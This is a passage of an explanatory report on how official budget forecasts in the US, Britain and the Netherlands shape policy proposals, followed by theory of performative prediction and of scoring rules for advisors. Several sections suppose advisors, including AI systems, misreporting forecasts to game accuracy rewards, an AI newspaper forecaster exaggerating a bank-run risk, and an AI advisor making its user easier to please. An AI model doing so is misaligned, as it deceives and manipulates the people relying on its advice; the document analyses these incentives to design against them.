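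For the 2021 edition, CPB let parties request advance costings of large packages and reforms, and seven did. One of them, Forum for Democracy, wasn't among the ten parties in the published comparison, so a party could learn what its ideas would cost without showing voters the full results. CPB liked the arrangement but planned to limit it because it created so much work.

CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025) again covered ten parties: GroenLinks-PvdA, VVD, NSC, D66, BBB, CDA, SGP, ChristenUnie, Volt and JA21. NSC and BBB took part for the first time. The report did not include Geert Wilders's PVV, which had won the most seats in the 2023 election. Parties that expect to do badly, or don't want to make their plans that specific, can stay out. Any influence CPB has on party plans therefore applies mainly to parties willing to be compared.

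### How the three systems differ

| | CBO (United States) | OBR (Britain) | CPB (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get private estimates | Mainly committee staff | The government | Political parties |
| Number of rounds | No fixed number | Usually three without new policies and two with them; only one of the first kind shared in October 2026 | Advance costings of large packages, then a single published exercise |
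| Limit | Often an exact dollar amount, which Congress can waive | Zero, plus any margin the chancellor wants | None |
| What it publishes | Usually one cost estimate per bill | A central forecast, the chance of meeting each rule, and alternative scenarios | Many measures, including the budget, household incomes and long-term effects |

Official forecasts can reshape the options decision-makers consider even without congressional budget rules. Reeves's team revised benefits to reach a number that no rule required, and Dutch parties appear to adjust their plans without any limit. A sharp limit may still affect how people adjust. In Britain and the United States, some packages end up almost exactly at a chosen number. Dutch parties have no such number to hit, so they have more reason to look for improvements that voters will notice.

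Limiting the number of rounds may achieve less than hoped. The Treasury saw only two rounds of the OBR's forecast with its policies included, and it still came within £2 million of the old margin. It could work out most of the answer itself because the OBR explains its methods openly. Fewer rounds would be a greater obstacle for a drafter who doesn't understand the model.

Publishing more numbers doesn't remove the pressure either. In March 2025 the OBR published the chance of meeting the rule and several alternative scenarios, but the rule depended on the central forecast, so the Treasury worked to that number. CPB's many indicators make it harder for one figure to dominate, but they also omit things. Several people told Overvest and colleagues that the costings included what parties would spend on education but not the possible benefits.

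We can't tell from three countries which of these features matters most, because the countries differ in too many other ways. A British government with a majority can usually pass its budget, while a congressional committee has to bargain for votes. A Dutch party expects to negotiate a coalition after the election, so its costed plan is partly an opening offer. All three forecasters are also well known and well documented, and researchers would be much less likely to study an office in this way if politicians ignored it.

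A better test would compare one country before and after it changed its rules. Britain now allows this comparison, but so far with only one budget, in October 2026. The headroom and the chancellor had also changed within the previous year, and in earlier crises the OBR had sometimes managed only one pre-measures round.

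## Theory: forecasts that change what they predict

Like lawmakers and ministers, the public responds to forecasts. Drivers avoid roads that a traffic service predicts will be busy, and depositors leave banks that analysts expect to fail. If enough people respond, they can make a forecast wrong, or make it right when it would otherwise have been wrong. Economists have studied this problem since the 1920s, and computer scientists since 2020. Their work explains when a published forecast can be correct and why a correct forecast can still do harm. It is less useful for understanding forecasts that determine which proposals people write, but a small extension of the theory shows how a forecaster with a perfect record can stop anyone from writing the best proposal.

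### Whether a published forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. His reason, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), was that people act on a forecast that has enough authority and reach, and their actions change the outcome. Forecasting a natural event, such as an eclipse, does not change it.

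Two replies appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered forecasts of prices. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. All three argued that at least one possible forecast would still come true if published, provided that the outcome stays within limits and doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

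Suppose officials publish a forecast of election turnout. If they forecast that nobody will vote, 70 percent of people vote, because each vote would count for a lot. If they forecast that everybody will vote, only 30 percent do. The first forecast is too low and the second too high, so if turnout changes without jumps as the forecast rises, some forecast in between must be exactly right. If turnout falls in a straight line, that forecast is 50 percent, because 70 − 0.4 × 50 = 50.

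A square graph shows why. The forecast runs along the bottom and the actual turnout up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the two are equal. A line showing the turnout that each forecast would produce runs from the left edge to the right edge. If the line is unbroken, it has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point, called a fixed point, comes true. Proving this for forecasts of several quantities at once requires a harder theorem, by L. E. J. Brouwer, but the idea is the same.

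Grunberg and Modigliani's proof shows that a correct public forecast exists but not how to find it, so they were too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulty is making a correct private forecast, one that nobody else sees. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would have to know how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast. If half the public ignored the turnout forecast and voted at the 70 percent rate, the correct forecast would rise from 50 percent to about 58 percent.

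Palacio-Vera's own model requires less of the forecaster, because people correct their expectations after each mistake. When enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. The forecaster must still be able to make a correct private forecast.

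Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of markets under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public forecast could fail to exist even when the economy was otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast used only a very narrow class of data.

Budget limits cause a simpler problem, because they can make Congress's response to the forecast jump. Suppose Congress will pass a bill unchanged if its forecast cost is $100 billion or less, and the bill will then cost $105 billion. If the forecast is higher, Congress will trim the bill's cost to $95 billion. Forecasts of $100 billion or less are then too low, and higher ones are too high. No forecast comes true, because the line in the square jumps over the diagonal.

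CBO avoids this problem by scoring each text separately. It makes conditional forecasts, estimating what would happen if Congress took a given action. CBO can estimate that the original bill would cost $105 billion and the trimmed one $95 billion, and both estimates can be right. Morgenstern's problem arises only if publishing a score changes how the law works after it passes, as when equipment suppliers read that few clinics will apply for a grant. But the score can still influence which text Congress votes on.

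### Models that change their own data

The early theory dealt with forecasts of a single number, such as a price or a vote share. A bank's computer model instead makes a separate prediction about each borrower. If the bank charges more interest to people with a high predicted risk of default, the higher payments make them more likely to default. The model's predictions therefore change the data that the bank later uses to check and update the model.

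In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and three colleagues gave this situation a general mathematical form. They write θ for the model's settings, which determine its predictions, and z for one piece of data, such as a borrower's finances and whether the borrower repaid. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on that piece of data. A function D, called the distribution map, gives the distribution of data, D(θ), that results when the bank uses a model with settings θ.

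Performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that it causes:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

θ appears twice in this formula because the model affects both the predictions and the data. Two different goals follow from this. A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest performative risk of all the available models:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

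A performatively stable model, θ_PS, is the best fit to the data that it has itself caused:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

In the second formula the data stay fixed while the bank looks for a better model. This makes stability easy to check. The bank uses the model, collects data, and tests whether any other model fits those data better. Optimality is much harder to check, because the bank's data don't show what borrowers would have done under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never give anyone a reason to doubt it.

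They also distinguish two ways of lowering performative risk. Learning means fitting the existing data better, and steering means changing the world so that it becomes easier to predict. A bank could steer by charging its risky borrowers so much that nearly all of them default. Its predictions would become more accurate, but its borrowers would be worse off, and the bank might be too.

### When retraining settles down

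The usual way to deal with changing data is to retrain the model on the latest data, put the new version into use, and repeat. In this literature the procedure is called repeated risk minimisation. *Performative Prediction* includes a proof that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, which limits how far the data distribution can move when the model moves by one unit. That distance is the smallest average amount the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit. β is the smoothness of the loss, which limits how much its slope can change when a data point moves by one unit. A smaller β means a smoother loss. So retraining works if the data respond weakly to the model and a small change in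 the data can't move the best-fitting model very far.

The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If they start a distance d apart, their data are at most εd apart, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the retrained models are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the stable model by εβ/γ or less. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about a thousand. If the ratio is one or more, the proof no longer guarantees convergence, although retraining may still converge.

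Suppose, for example, that the number of cars on a road is 100 + b × forecast, where b is negative because drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy. Retraining means using the latest traffic count as the next forecast. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β both equal 1 and ε is the absolute value of b, so the theorem guarantees convergence if b is between −1 and 1.

| Round | Forecast (b = −0.5) | Cars (b = −0.5) | Forecast (b = −1.2) | Cars (b = −1.2) |
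|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 | 40 | 52 |
| 3 | 75 | 62.5 | 52 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 37.6 | 54.9 |
| 5 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 54.9 | 34.1 |
| Eventually | 66.7 | 66.7 | Switches between 0 and 100 | Switches between 100 and 0 |

With b = −0.5, one driver takes another route because of the forecast for every two cars it predicts. The forecasts overshoot by less each time and settle at 100 / 1.5, or about 66.7.

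With b = −1.2, drivers overreact. The 1954 argument still guarantees that a correct forecast exists, at 100 / 2.2, or about 45.5, but ordinary retraining moves away from it unless the forecaster starts there. A first forecast of 50 is about 4.5 above the correct one, the next is about 5.5 below it, and the gap grows by a fifth each round. Because the number of cars can't fall below zero, the forecasts end up switching between 0 and 100.

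One remedy is to keep using old data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. On the road where drivers overreact, a forecaster could forecast the average of the last two traffic counts. After the first two rounds, the forecasts would be 46, 48.4, 43.4, 44.9 and 47.0, and would gradually settle at 45.5.

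A forecaster who understands the drivers can do better still by using the first two rounds to work out b and calculate the correct forecast immediately. In those rounds, lowering the forecast by 10 cars brought 12 more onto the road. On a real road, the weather and the time of year would also affect the counts, so estimating b would take many more rounds.

Official forecasters seldom get many chances to revise a forecast after seeing its effects. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider repeatedly retraining a model practical only where data are easy to collect, usually in a simulation. Traffic may adjust to a new forecast within hours, but a bank may wait years to find out who defaults. A budget office would wait at least as long to see what a law costs, and by then Congress may have changed the law.

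### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A self-consistent forecast, one that comes true once people have reacted to it, can still be harmful. Suppose a trusted analyst predicts that a bank will fail, so depositors withdraw their money and it does. If the analyst had predicted that the bank would survive, depositors would have stayed and that forecast would also have been right. Palacio-Vera calls people who copy what they expect others to do "trackers", and finds that when nearly everyone is a tracker, a fully believed forecast can make itself true. In the drawing of the square, the line touches the diagonal more than once, and the fixed-point argument doesn't distinguish the good outcome from the bad one.

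The same thing can happen in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes models that predict whether a patient will die. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction, and the prediction will look correct in the hospital's data. Retraining the model on that data will make it more confident about similar patients.

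Their contrasting example is a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Staff give high-risk patients extra follow-up care, which keeps some of them well, so the model appears to have overestimated their risk. If the hospital retrains it on these results, it may underestimate the risk of later patients, who could then miss out on the care. An evaluation based only on accuracy would therefore favor the harmful model over the useful one.

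Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe this as a tension between forecasting and steering. Their example is a warning system that predicts whether pupils will graduate. Let y be 1 if a pupil graduates and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ be the prediction. A forecaster who wants to be accurate would minimise the squared error, (ŷ − y)². A school that wants its pupils to graduate would minimise 1 − y, which doesn't depend on how accurate the prediction is.

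Suppose a pupil has a 40 percent chance of graduating without help and an 80 percent chance with it. If the system predicts 40 percent, the school helps and the prediction is 40 points too low. If the system predicts 80 percent, the school does nothing and the prediction is 40 points too high. The system can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, one for each decision. Both can be right, and the school can see that its help would raise the pupil's chance of graduating by 40 points.

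Kim and Perdomo proved that a single model of this kind can support near-optimal decisions for many different goals, including opposite ones. Its users can choose the goal after training. Kim and Perdomo's method learns from data with randomly assigned decisions, because otherwise the pupils who got help might differ in other ways from those who didn't.

They also assume that a prediction about one pupil affects only that pupil. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a real school has limited resources, so helping one pupil may mean less help for another. Congress has the same difficulty when bills compete for money under a single limit.

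#### Calibration isn't enough

Forecasters often aim to be calibrated, meaning that about 30 percent of the events they give a 30 percent chance happen. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can achieve this however their forecasts affect the outcomes, as long as the outcomes stay within limits. This result answers Morgenstern more fully than the 1954 proofs did, because it includes an efficient procedure for finding the forecasts and allows for sudden jumps in how outcomes respond to them.

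The procedure may have to choose forecasts partly at random. In the earlier example, any forecast up to $100 billion led to a cost of $105 billion, and any higher forecast led to a cost of $95 billion. A forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish a number just below $100 billion or just above it. The average forecast and the average cost would both be $100 billion. These forecasts would pass any test that treats the two numbers as practically the same, but each would miss by about $5 billion.

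Perdomo gives an example with the widest possible gap. An event's true chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point lower otherwise. A forecaster who randomly alternates between 50 percent and slightly more is practically calibrated, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A forecast of zero would make the event happen only 1 percent of the time, with an average squared error of 0.01.

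A forecast of 100 percent would do equally well. If the event is a bank failure, one of these forecasts nearly always saves the bank and the other nearly always destroys it, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. A performatively optimal forecast can therefore be bad for the people affected, unless the loss measures what they care about. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't necessarily make their forecasts self-consistent either.

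These problems are smaller when people barely respond to the forecast. Under the usual assumptions about the loss, the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most a fixed multiple of the sensitivity ε. A weather service can mostly ignore the distinction between them, but a budget office whose estimates determine which bills survive has more reason to worry about it.

### How much researchers have tested

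There is much more theory than evidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map, which shows how the data change depending on which model is used. Collecting such a dataset would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, because researchers would have to use each model on real people and wait for them to react.

Most experiments instead take an existing dataset and add a formula for how people respond. In the most common version, people change their details to get a better prediction, and larger changes are harder to make. A loan applicant, for example, might take a second job to raise their income. Such experiments can show whether a method works if the formula is right, but not whether real applicants behave that way. The survey calls for standard benchmarks and more realistic data.

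Kehrenberg and colleagues also question whether researchers should use these methods everywhere they could. For elections, they would prefer a simple forecast that outsiders can check and that doesn't try to manipulate voters, even though modeling how voters react might make the forecast more accurate. A similar argument supports CBO's practice of taking each bill as written.

Fybish and Susnjak propose a grid for practitioners that rates how strongly a model's predictions change the data and how much those changes matter, each as low, medium or high. The grid is a sensible starting point, but they define the levels intuitively, so two people could easily rate the same model differently. A forecast's effect on cases that never appear in the data is especially hard to rate.

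### The proposals nobody drafts

Most of these models describe people who change their details, or outcomes that change, in response to a prediction. Budget scoring often works differently, because drafters decide which bills will exist. The closest parallel in the literature is a feedback loop in lending that Fybish and Susnjak describe. A bank that approves loans based on a model's predictions learns only whether the approved borrowers repaid, so its data will never show whether it was wrong to reject someone.

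The theory can describe bills in a similar way. Let X be all the proposals that drafters could write, and let F be the forecasting rule, which gives each proposal x a score F(x). The option set is then O(F), the proposals that drafters actually put forward when they expect the forecaster to use F. Let c(x) be a proposal's true cost and V(x) its value to the public after subtracting that cost. Two quantities now matter:

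Forecast error = average of (F(x) − c(x))² over the proposals in O(F)

Lost value = highest V(x) in X − highest V(x) in O(F)

The forecast error covers only proposals that exist, so it can be zero even when the lost value is large. In an invented example about repairing bridges, Congress won't consider any proposal with an official cost estimate above $100 billion.

| Proposal | Score | True cost | Benefit | Value after cost | Does anyone draft it? |
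|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair every bridge by a new method | $110 billion | $95 billion | $200 billion | $105 billion | No |
| Repair the busiest bridges | $98 billion | $98 billion | $150 billion | $52 billion | Yes |
| Repair them more slowly | $90 billion | $90 billion | $130 billion | $40 billion | Yes |

Congress passes the second proposal. Years later, auditors find that it cost $98 billion, exactly as forecast. The first proposal would have cost less and been worth $53 billion more, but the forecaster overestimated the cost of the new method and the drafters knew the proposal would fail.

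Retraining can't correct the mistake, because the forecaster's data contain no bill that used the new method. The forecast is performatively stable, since no other forecast fits the existing bills better. It is also performatively optimal if the loss measures only accuracy, because its error on the bills it causes is zero. So a forecaster could meet both standards and still have cost the public $53 billion.

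An underestimate would be easier to discover. If the forecaster had scored the new method at $80 billion, Congress might have passed that proposal, and auditors would have noticed that it cost $95 billion. Underestimates are therefore easier to find in the record of enacted bills than overestimates, even without the added bias from choosing the best of several noisy scores. A forecaster that learned only from this record might raise all its estimates, pushing more good proposals over the limit.

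More accurate predictions wouldn't always bring the best proposal back. If the new method actually cost $110 billion and the forecaster predicted this correctly, drafters would still leave it out because it exceeds the $100 billion limit. If Congress can't afford more than that, the limit has worked as intended. But if Congress set the limit only to avoid waste, it has excluded a proposal worth $90 billion after its cost in favour of one worth $52 billion.

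A score can also improve the option set. A drafter who learns that a bill will cost more than intended may find a cheaper way to do the same thing, which nobody would have looked for without the score. The lost value formula compares the option set with everything drafters could write, a standard no forecaster will meet. For a real decision, it is more useful to compare two rules, F and G, by the best proposal in O(F) and the best in O(G).

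That comparison is difficult because a legislature usually has only one scoring rule at a time, so we can't tell from its bills what drafters would write under another. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the same problem for predictive models, where data produced under a single model don't show how outcomes would respond to different predictions. Sarin's recalculated scores show how a known proposal would fare under different rules, but not which new proposals those rules would encourage.

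Drafters also respond to what they believe the rule is, and they can be mistaken. The Dutch party, for example, dropped a temporary measure because it misread CPB's guidance. Clearer guidance would have prevented that, but it wouldn't help in the bridge case, where drafters correctly predicted the score but the score was wrong. Someone outside the drafting process would have to see the estimate to catch that error. If CBO published estimates for possible bridge repairs in advance, as the Dutch planning agencies do for other measures, an engineer who knew the new method could dispute the $110 billion figure before drafters gave up on the idea.

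## Theory: rewarding an advisor whose forecast decides the action

In the bridge example, the forecaster made an honest mistake about a proposal, and it went unnoticed because nobody drafted the proposal. An advisor could also deliberately exploit the fact that forecasts about untaken actions go unchecked. If a decision-maker rewards accuracy and always takes the action with the best forecast, the advisor can get a larger reward by understating the benefits of a good action whose result is hard to predict. The usual ways of rewarding accuracy can't prevent this. Economists and computer scientists have designed other rewards that can, but each has a drawback, and all of them assume that somebody has already listed the options.

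### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule rewards or penalizes forecasters based on their forecast and what then happens. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The best-known example is squared error. A forecaster who gives an event probability p pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

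q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p = q. The term q(1 − q) is unavoidable, because even someone who knows the exact chance of rain can't know whether it will rain. A weather forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent expects a total penalty of 0.21 for saying 30 percent and 0.25 for saying 50 percent.

The unavoidable part of the penalty is largest when the event has a 50 percent chance of happening and disappears at 0 and 100 percent. Weather forecasters can't reduce this part because they can't change the weather, but forecasters who can influence the event can lower their penalty by making it more predictable.

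### When the forecast picks the action

Suppose action A succeeds 60 percent of the time and action B 10 percent. The decision-maker takes whichever action the advisor says is more likely to succeed, then scores the advisor's forecast for that action by squared error.

| Advisor's report | Action taken | True chance of success | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60 percent, B 10 percent (honest) | A | 60 percent | 0.24 |
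| A 5 percent, B 10 percent | B | 10 percent | 0.09 |

Lying about A cuts the advisor's expected error by more than half, but it also cuts the decision-maker's chance of success by five-sixths. The decision-maker never tries A, so the false report is never tested, and the advisor's record looks excellent because the report about B is true.

Accuracy and good advice don't always conflict. If A succeeded 95 percent of the time, the honest report would have an expected error of about 0.05 and the advisor would have no reason to lie. They conflict when the best action is a gamble and a worse one is predictable. Even an action that is certain to fail suits such an advisor very well, because the advisor can forecast the failure accurately.

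In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. Their result, as restated in Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), covers a single advisor who forecasts the result of every action, and a decision-maker who always takes the action whose forecast they like best. The scoring rule must be symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels "success" and "failure" leaves the scores unchanged. Under these conditions, no rule can guarantee both that the decision-maker takes the best action and that only a truthful forecast for that action earns the advisor the best expected score.

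Suppose a symmetric, strictly proper rule scores only the forecast for the chosen action. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the true chance of success is q. Because the rule is strictly proper, the graph of G curves upwards like a bowl. By symmetry, G(25%) equals G(75%), and since 50 percent is halfway between 25 and 75 percent, G(50%) is lower than both. The advisor therefore prefers an action with a 25 percent chance of success to one with a 50 percent chance, but the decision-maker prefers the action with the 50 percent chance.

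Markets have a similar problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each action, and the organiser takes the most promising action and cancels bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third.

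The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast. If this trader is honest, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader is paid for correcting the solar forecast. This trader looks for an action that the market has misjudged rather than a predictable one.

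### Asking for a single forecast

The advisor in these examples makes a conditional forecast for each action. Asking instead for a single forecast of what will happen once everyone has reacted creates other problems, even though it might seem safer.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50 percent. Cases are always low with distancing and always high without it. As with the bill that Congress trims only if it looks too expensive, no single forecast can come true. But a conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and another of few cases with it can both be right.

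This works if the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision. If people read that cases will be high without distancing and stay home without being told to, the forecast has changed the result it describes. Suppose we know only which variables can influence which others. Boeken and colleagues proved that a correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision. They acknowledge that this condition may be hard to justify in practice.

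Even when a correct single forecast exists, paying for accuracy may not produce it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes a probability p, the true chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

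If the newspaper forecasts a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run, the true chance becomes the one it forecast. The 10 and 90 percent forecasts each have an expected squared error of 0.09. But if the newspaper says that a run is certain, the true chance becomes 94.6 percent and the expected error falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. A system that maximised its accuracy would therefore exaggerate the danger and very probably cause a run, even though it could have honestly forecast 10 percent.

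Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this result holds beyond the example. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, and almost any smooth way the world might respond, the forecast with the best expected score does not match the probability it brings about, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 100 percent. A small departure from honesty brings a very small penalty, which depends on the square of the departure, while the gain from making the event more predictable is roughly proportional to the departure.

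For squared error, we can calculate the size of the exaggeration. If the best-scoring forecast p lies strictly between 0 and 100 percent, then

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′(p) is the rate at which the true chance rises with the forecast. If the chance rises by 0.2 points for each point of the forecast, an advisor who reports 80 percent is hiding a true chance of 74 percent. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

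For yes-or-no questions, scoring rules can make an advisor's exaggeration as small as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit, but this is provably impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies yes-or-no forecasts in a model with audits and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

Conditional forecasts are therefore the better starting point for a decision-maker with several options. The remaining problem is how to reward them, and each of the main remedies drops one of Othman and Sandholm's conditions.

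### Choosing at random

A decision-maker can test forecasts for unpromising actions by sometimes taking those actions. Suppose they take the action with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other action 10 percent of the time. They then divide the advisor's penalty by the probability of the action they took, so the penalty for a forecast tested one time in ten is multiplied by ten.

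The probabilities cancel out, so the advisor's expected penalty is the error for A plus the error for B, whichever action the decision-maker favours. With honest forecasts, the penalty is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If the advisor reports 5 percent for A, the error for A rises to about 0.54 and the total to 0.63, so the advisor no longer gains by steering the decision.

Random choice without the division isn't enough in this case, because the honest advisor's expected penalty would be 0.225, higher than the dishonest advisor's penalty of about 0.135. Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is strictly best for every action only if the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being taken.

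The decision-maker sometimes takes the worse action, which lowers the overall chance of success in the example from 60 to 55 percent. Taking B only 1 percent of the time would raise that to 59.5 percent, but the advisor's penalty would then be a hundred times larger whenever B came up. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves this kind of risk from a market's organiser to a third party. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) continues that work on running such markets through ordinary trading.

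A more serious difficulty is that the advisor may not believe the promise to choose at random. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, even with a tiny probability. Congress, for example, would not pass its least favourite bill one time in a hundred to keep CBO honest. But a school deciding which of a thousand pupils get extra help could randomise a few of those decisions, since each has small stakes. Software agents can randomise even more easily, and Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used scores of this kind to train simulated agents.

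#### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues propose another method for repeated decisions. Squared error favours B because the unavoidable part of the error is smaller for B. The decision-maker can estimate that part and subtract it, so the advisor's penalty depends only on the gap between the forecast and the true chance.

Suppose ten clinics adopt action A after the same forecast f, and a share s of them succeed. The estimated penalty is

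(f − s)² − s(1 − s)/9

The second term corrects for chance variation in a sample of ten clinics (the 9 is the sample size minus one). A single estimate can be slightly negative, but the average over many samples is the true squared gap. An honest advisor therefore expects a penalty of zero whether the decision-maker takes A or B.

This removes the reward for steering but adds no penalty for it. If the advisor lies about A and tells the truth about B, the decision-maker takes B and the expected penalty is still zero. The method also needs at least two results for every action taken, so it can't score a forecast about a law that Congress passes once.

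### Paying the advisor a share of the result

The decision-maker can also pay the advisor more when the action succeeds than when it fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* starts from the idea of giving an expert a share in the project. If the advisor gets $1,000 when the action succeeds, the advisor expects $600 from A and $100 from B, and so wants the decision-maker to take A.

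A fixed share doesn't ensure an honest number, because the advisor could say that A has a 99 percent chance of success and earn the same $600. The solution is to sell the advisor shares at a rising price. In a simple version, an advisor who forecasts a chance m for the chosen action receives 2m − m² if it succeeds and pays m² if it fails. When the true chance is q, the expected payment is

2mq − m² = q² − (m − q)²

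The advisor's best report is m = q, which earns q². That is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, so the advisor earns the most by giving an honest forecast for the better action. In effect, the advisor buys shares until the price of the next share equals that share's expected value, and the number it buys reveals its forecast.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that payments like this can't strictly reward accuracy about any detail of the forecast beyond the expected value of the result. If a company also paid for an accurate estimate of the chance of bankruptcy, for example, the advisor would again have a reason to recommend whichever project was easiest to predict.

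With an extra assumption, the decision-maker can learn more. If they know that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than 0.3, they can pay the advisor a share of the result plus an accuracy bonus of at most 0.3. The bonus encourages careful forecasts but is too small to make up for recommending a worse action. Boeken and colleagues proved that this works in general, but the assumption is quite strong, because the decision-maker must already know that no two options are close in value.

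Giving advisors a share of the project's result creates problems when there are several of them. None of them can be allowed to bet against the project, because they would then profit from bad advice. The decision-maker also can't pay each advisor by how much their report changed the forecast, the way a prediction market does. Some advisors will earn money for information that turns out to be useless.

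The decision-maker also needs a trustworthy measure of how well things went. They can judge the result afterwards instead of writing down all their values in advance, but Hudson warns that the result may change the person judging it. An AI advisor rewarded for its user's later satisfaction would benefit from advice that made the user easier to please. The method would also suit CBO badly, because members of Congress disagree about what counts as a successful law, and an agency rewarded according to the result would find it hard to stay nonpartisan.

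### Cancelling an outside interest

Some advisors care about the decision for reasons unrelated to their score. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely enough, in a private banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

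Suppose the kickback is $500, the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40 percent, and the forecaster believes it is 30 percent. If the mayor charges the forecaster $1,000 times the squared error, saying 40 percent instead of 30 raises the expected penalty by only $10, so the forecaster expects to come out $490 ahead by exaggerating.

Boutilier proved that the mayor can restore honesty only by paying the forecaster according to an ordinary proper scoring rule, minus the forecaster's private benefit. Here the mayor would deduct $500 whenever the ceremony takes place in the hall, so the forecaster would gain nothing from the choice of venue.

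The forecaster may refuse these terms, particularly if the mayor would probably rent the hall without any forecast. The mayor might have to offer up to $500 more to ensure the forecaster takes part. The mayor also needs to know the size of the kickback. If they know only that it is between $400 and $600, and always deduct the midpoint, they can be off by up to $100, and the forecaster can still gain up to that much by lying. The temptation is strongest when the chance of rain is close to 40 percent, but then the mayor hardly minds which venue they use.

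This remedy doesn't solve the problem with A and B, because holding the ceremony indoors doesn't affect the rain. It would still matter for an AI advisor whose developer sells one of the products being compared. To use it, someone would have to put a price on the developer's interest and ensure that the deduction influenced how the developer trained the system.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule and the decision-maker who always takes the best-looking action, but adds another forecaster. Each forecaster's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If the decision-maker takes a more predictable action, every forecaster's accuracy improves equally, so no one's score rises.

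Suppose two advisors, X and Y, both know the true chances for actions A and B. For each action, the decision-maker believes whichever advisor is more optimistic, then takes the action that looks best. Y's score is X's expected squared error minus Y's own.

| X's report | Y's report | Action taken | Y's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 |
| A 5 percent, B 10 percent | A 5 percent, B 10 percent | B | 0 |
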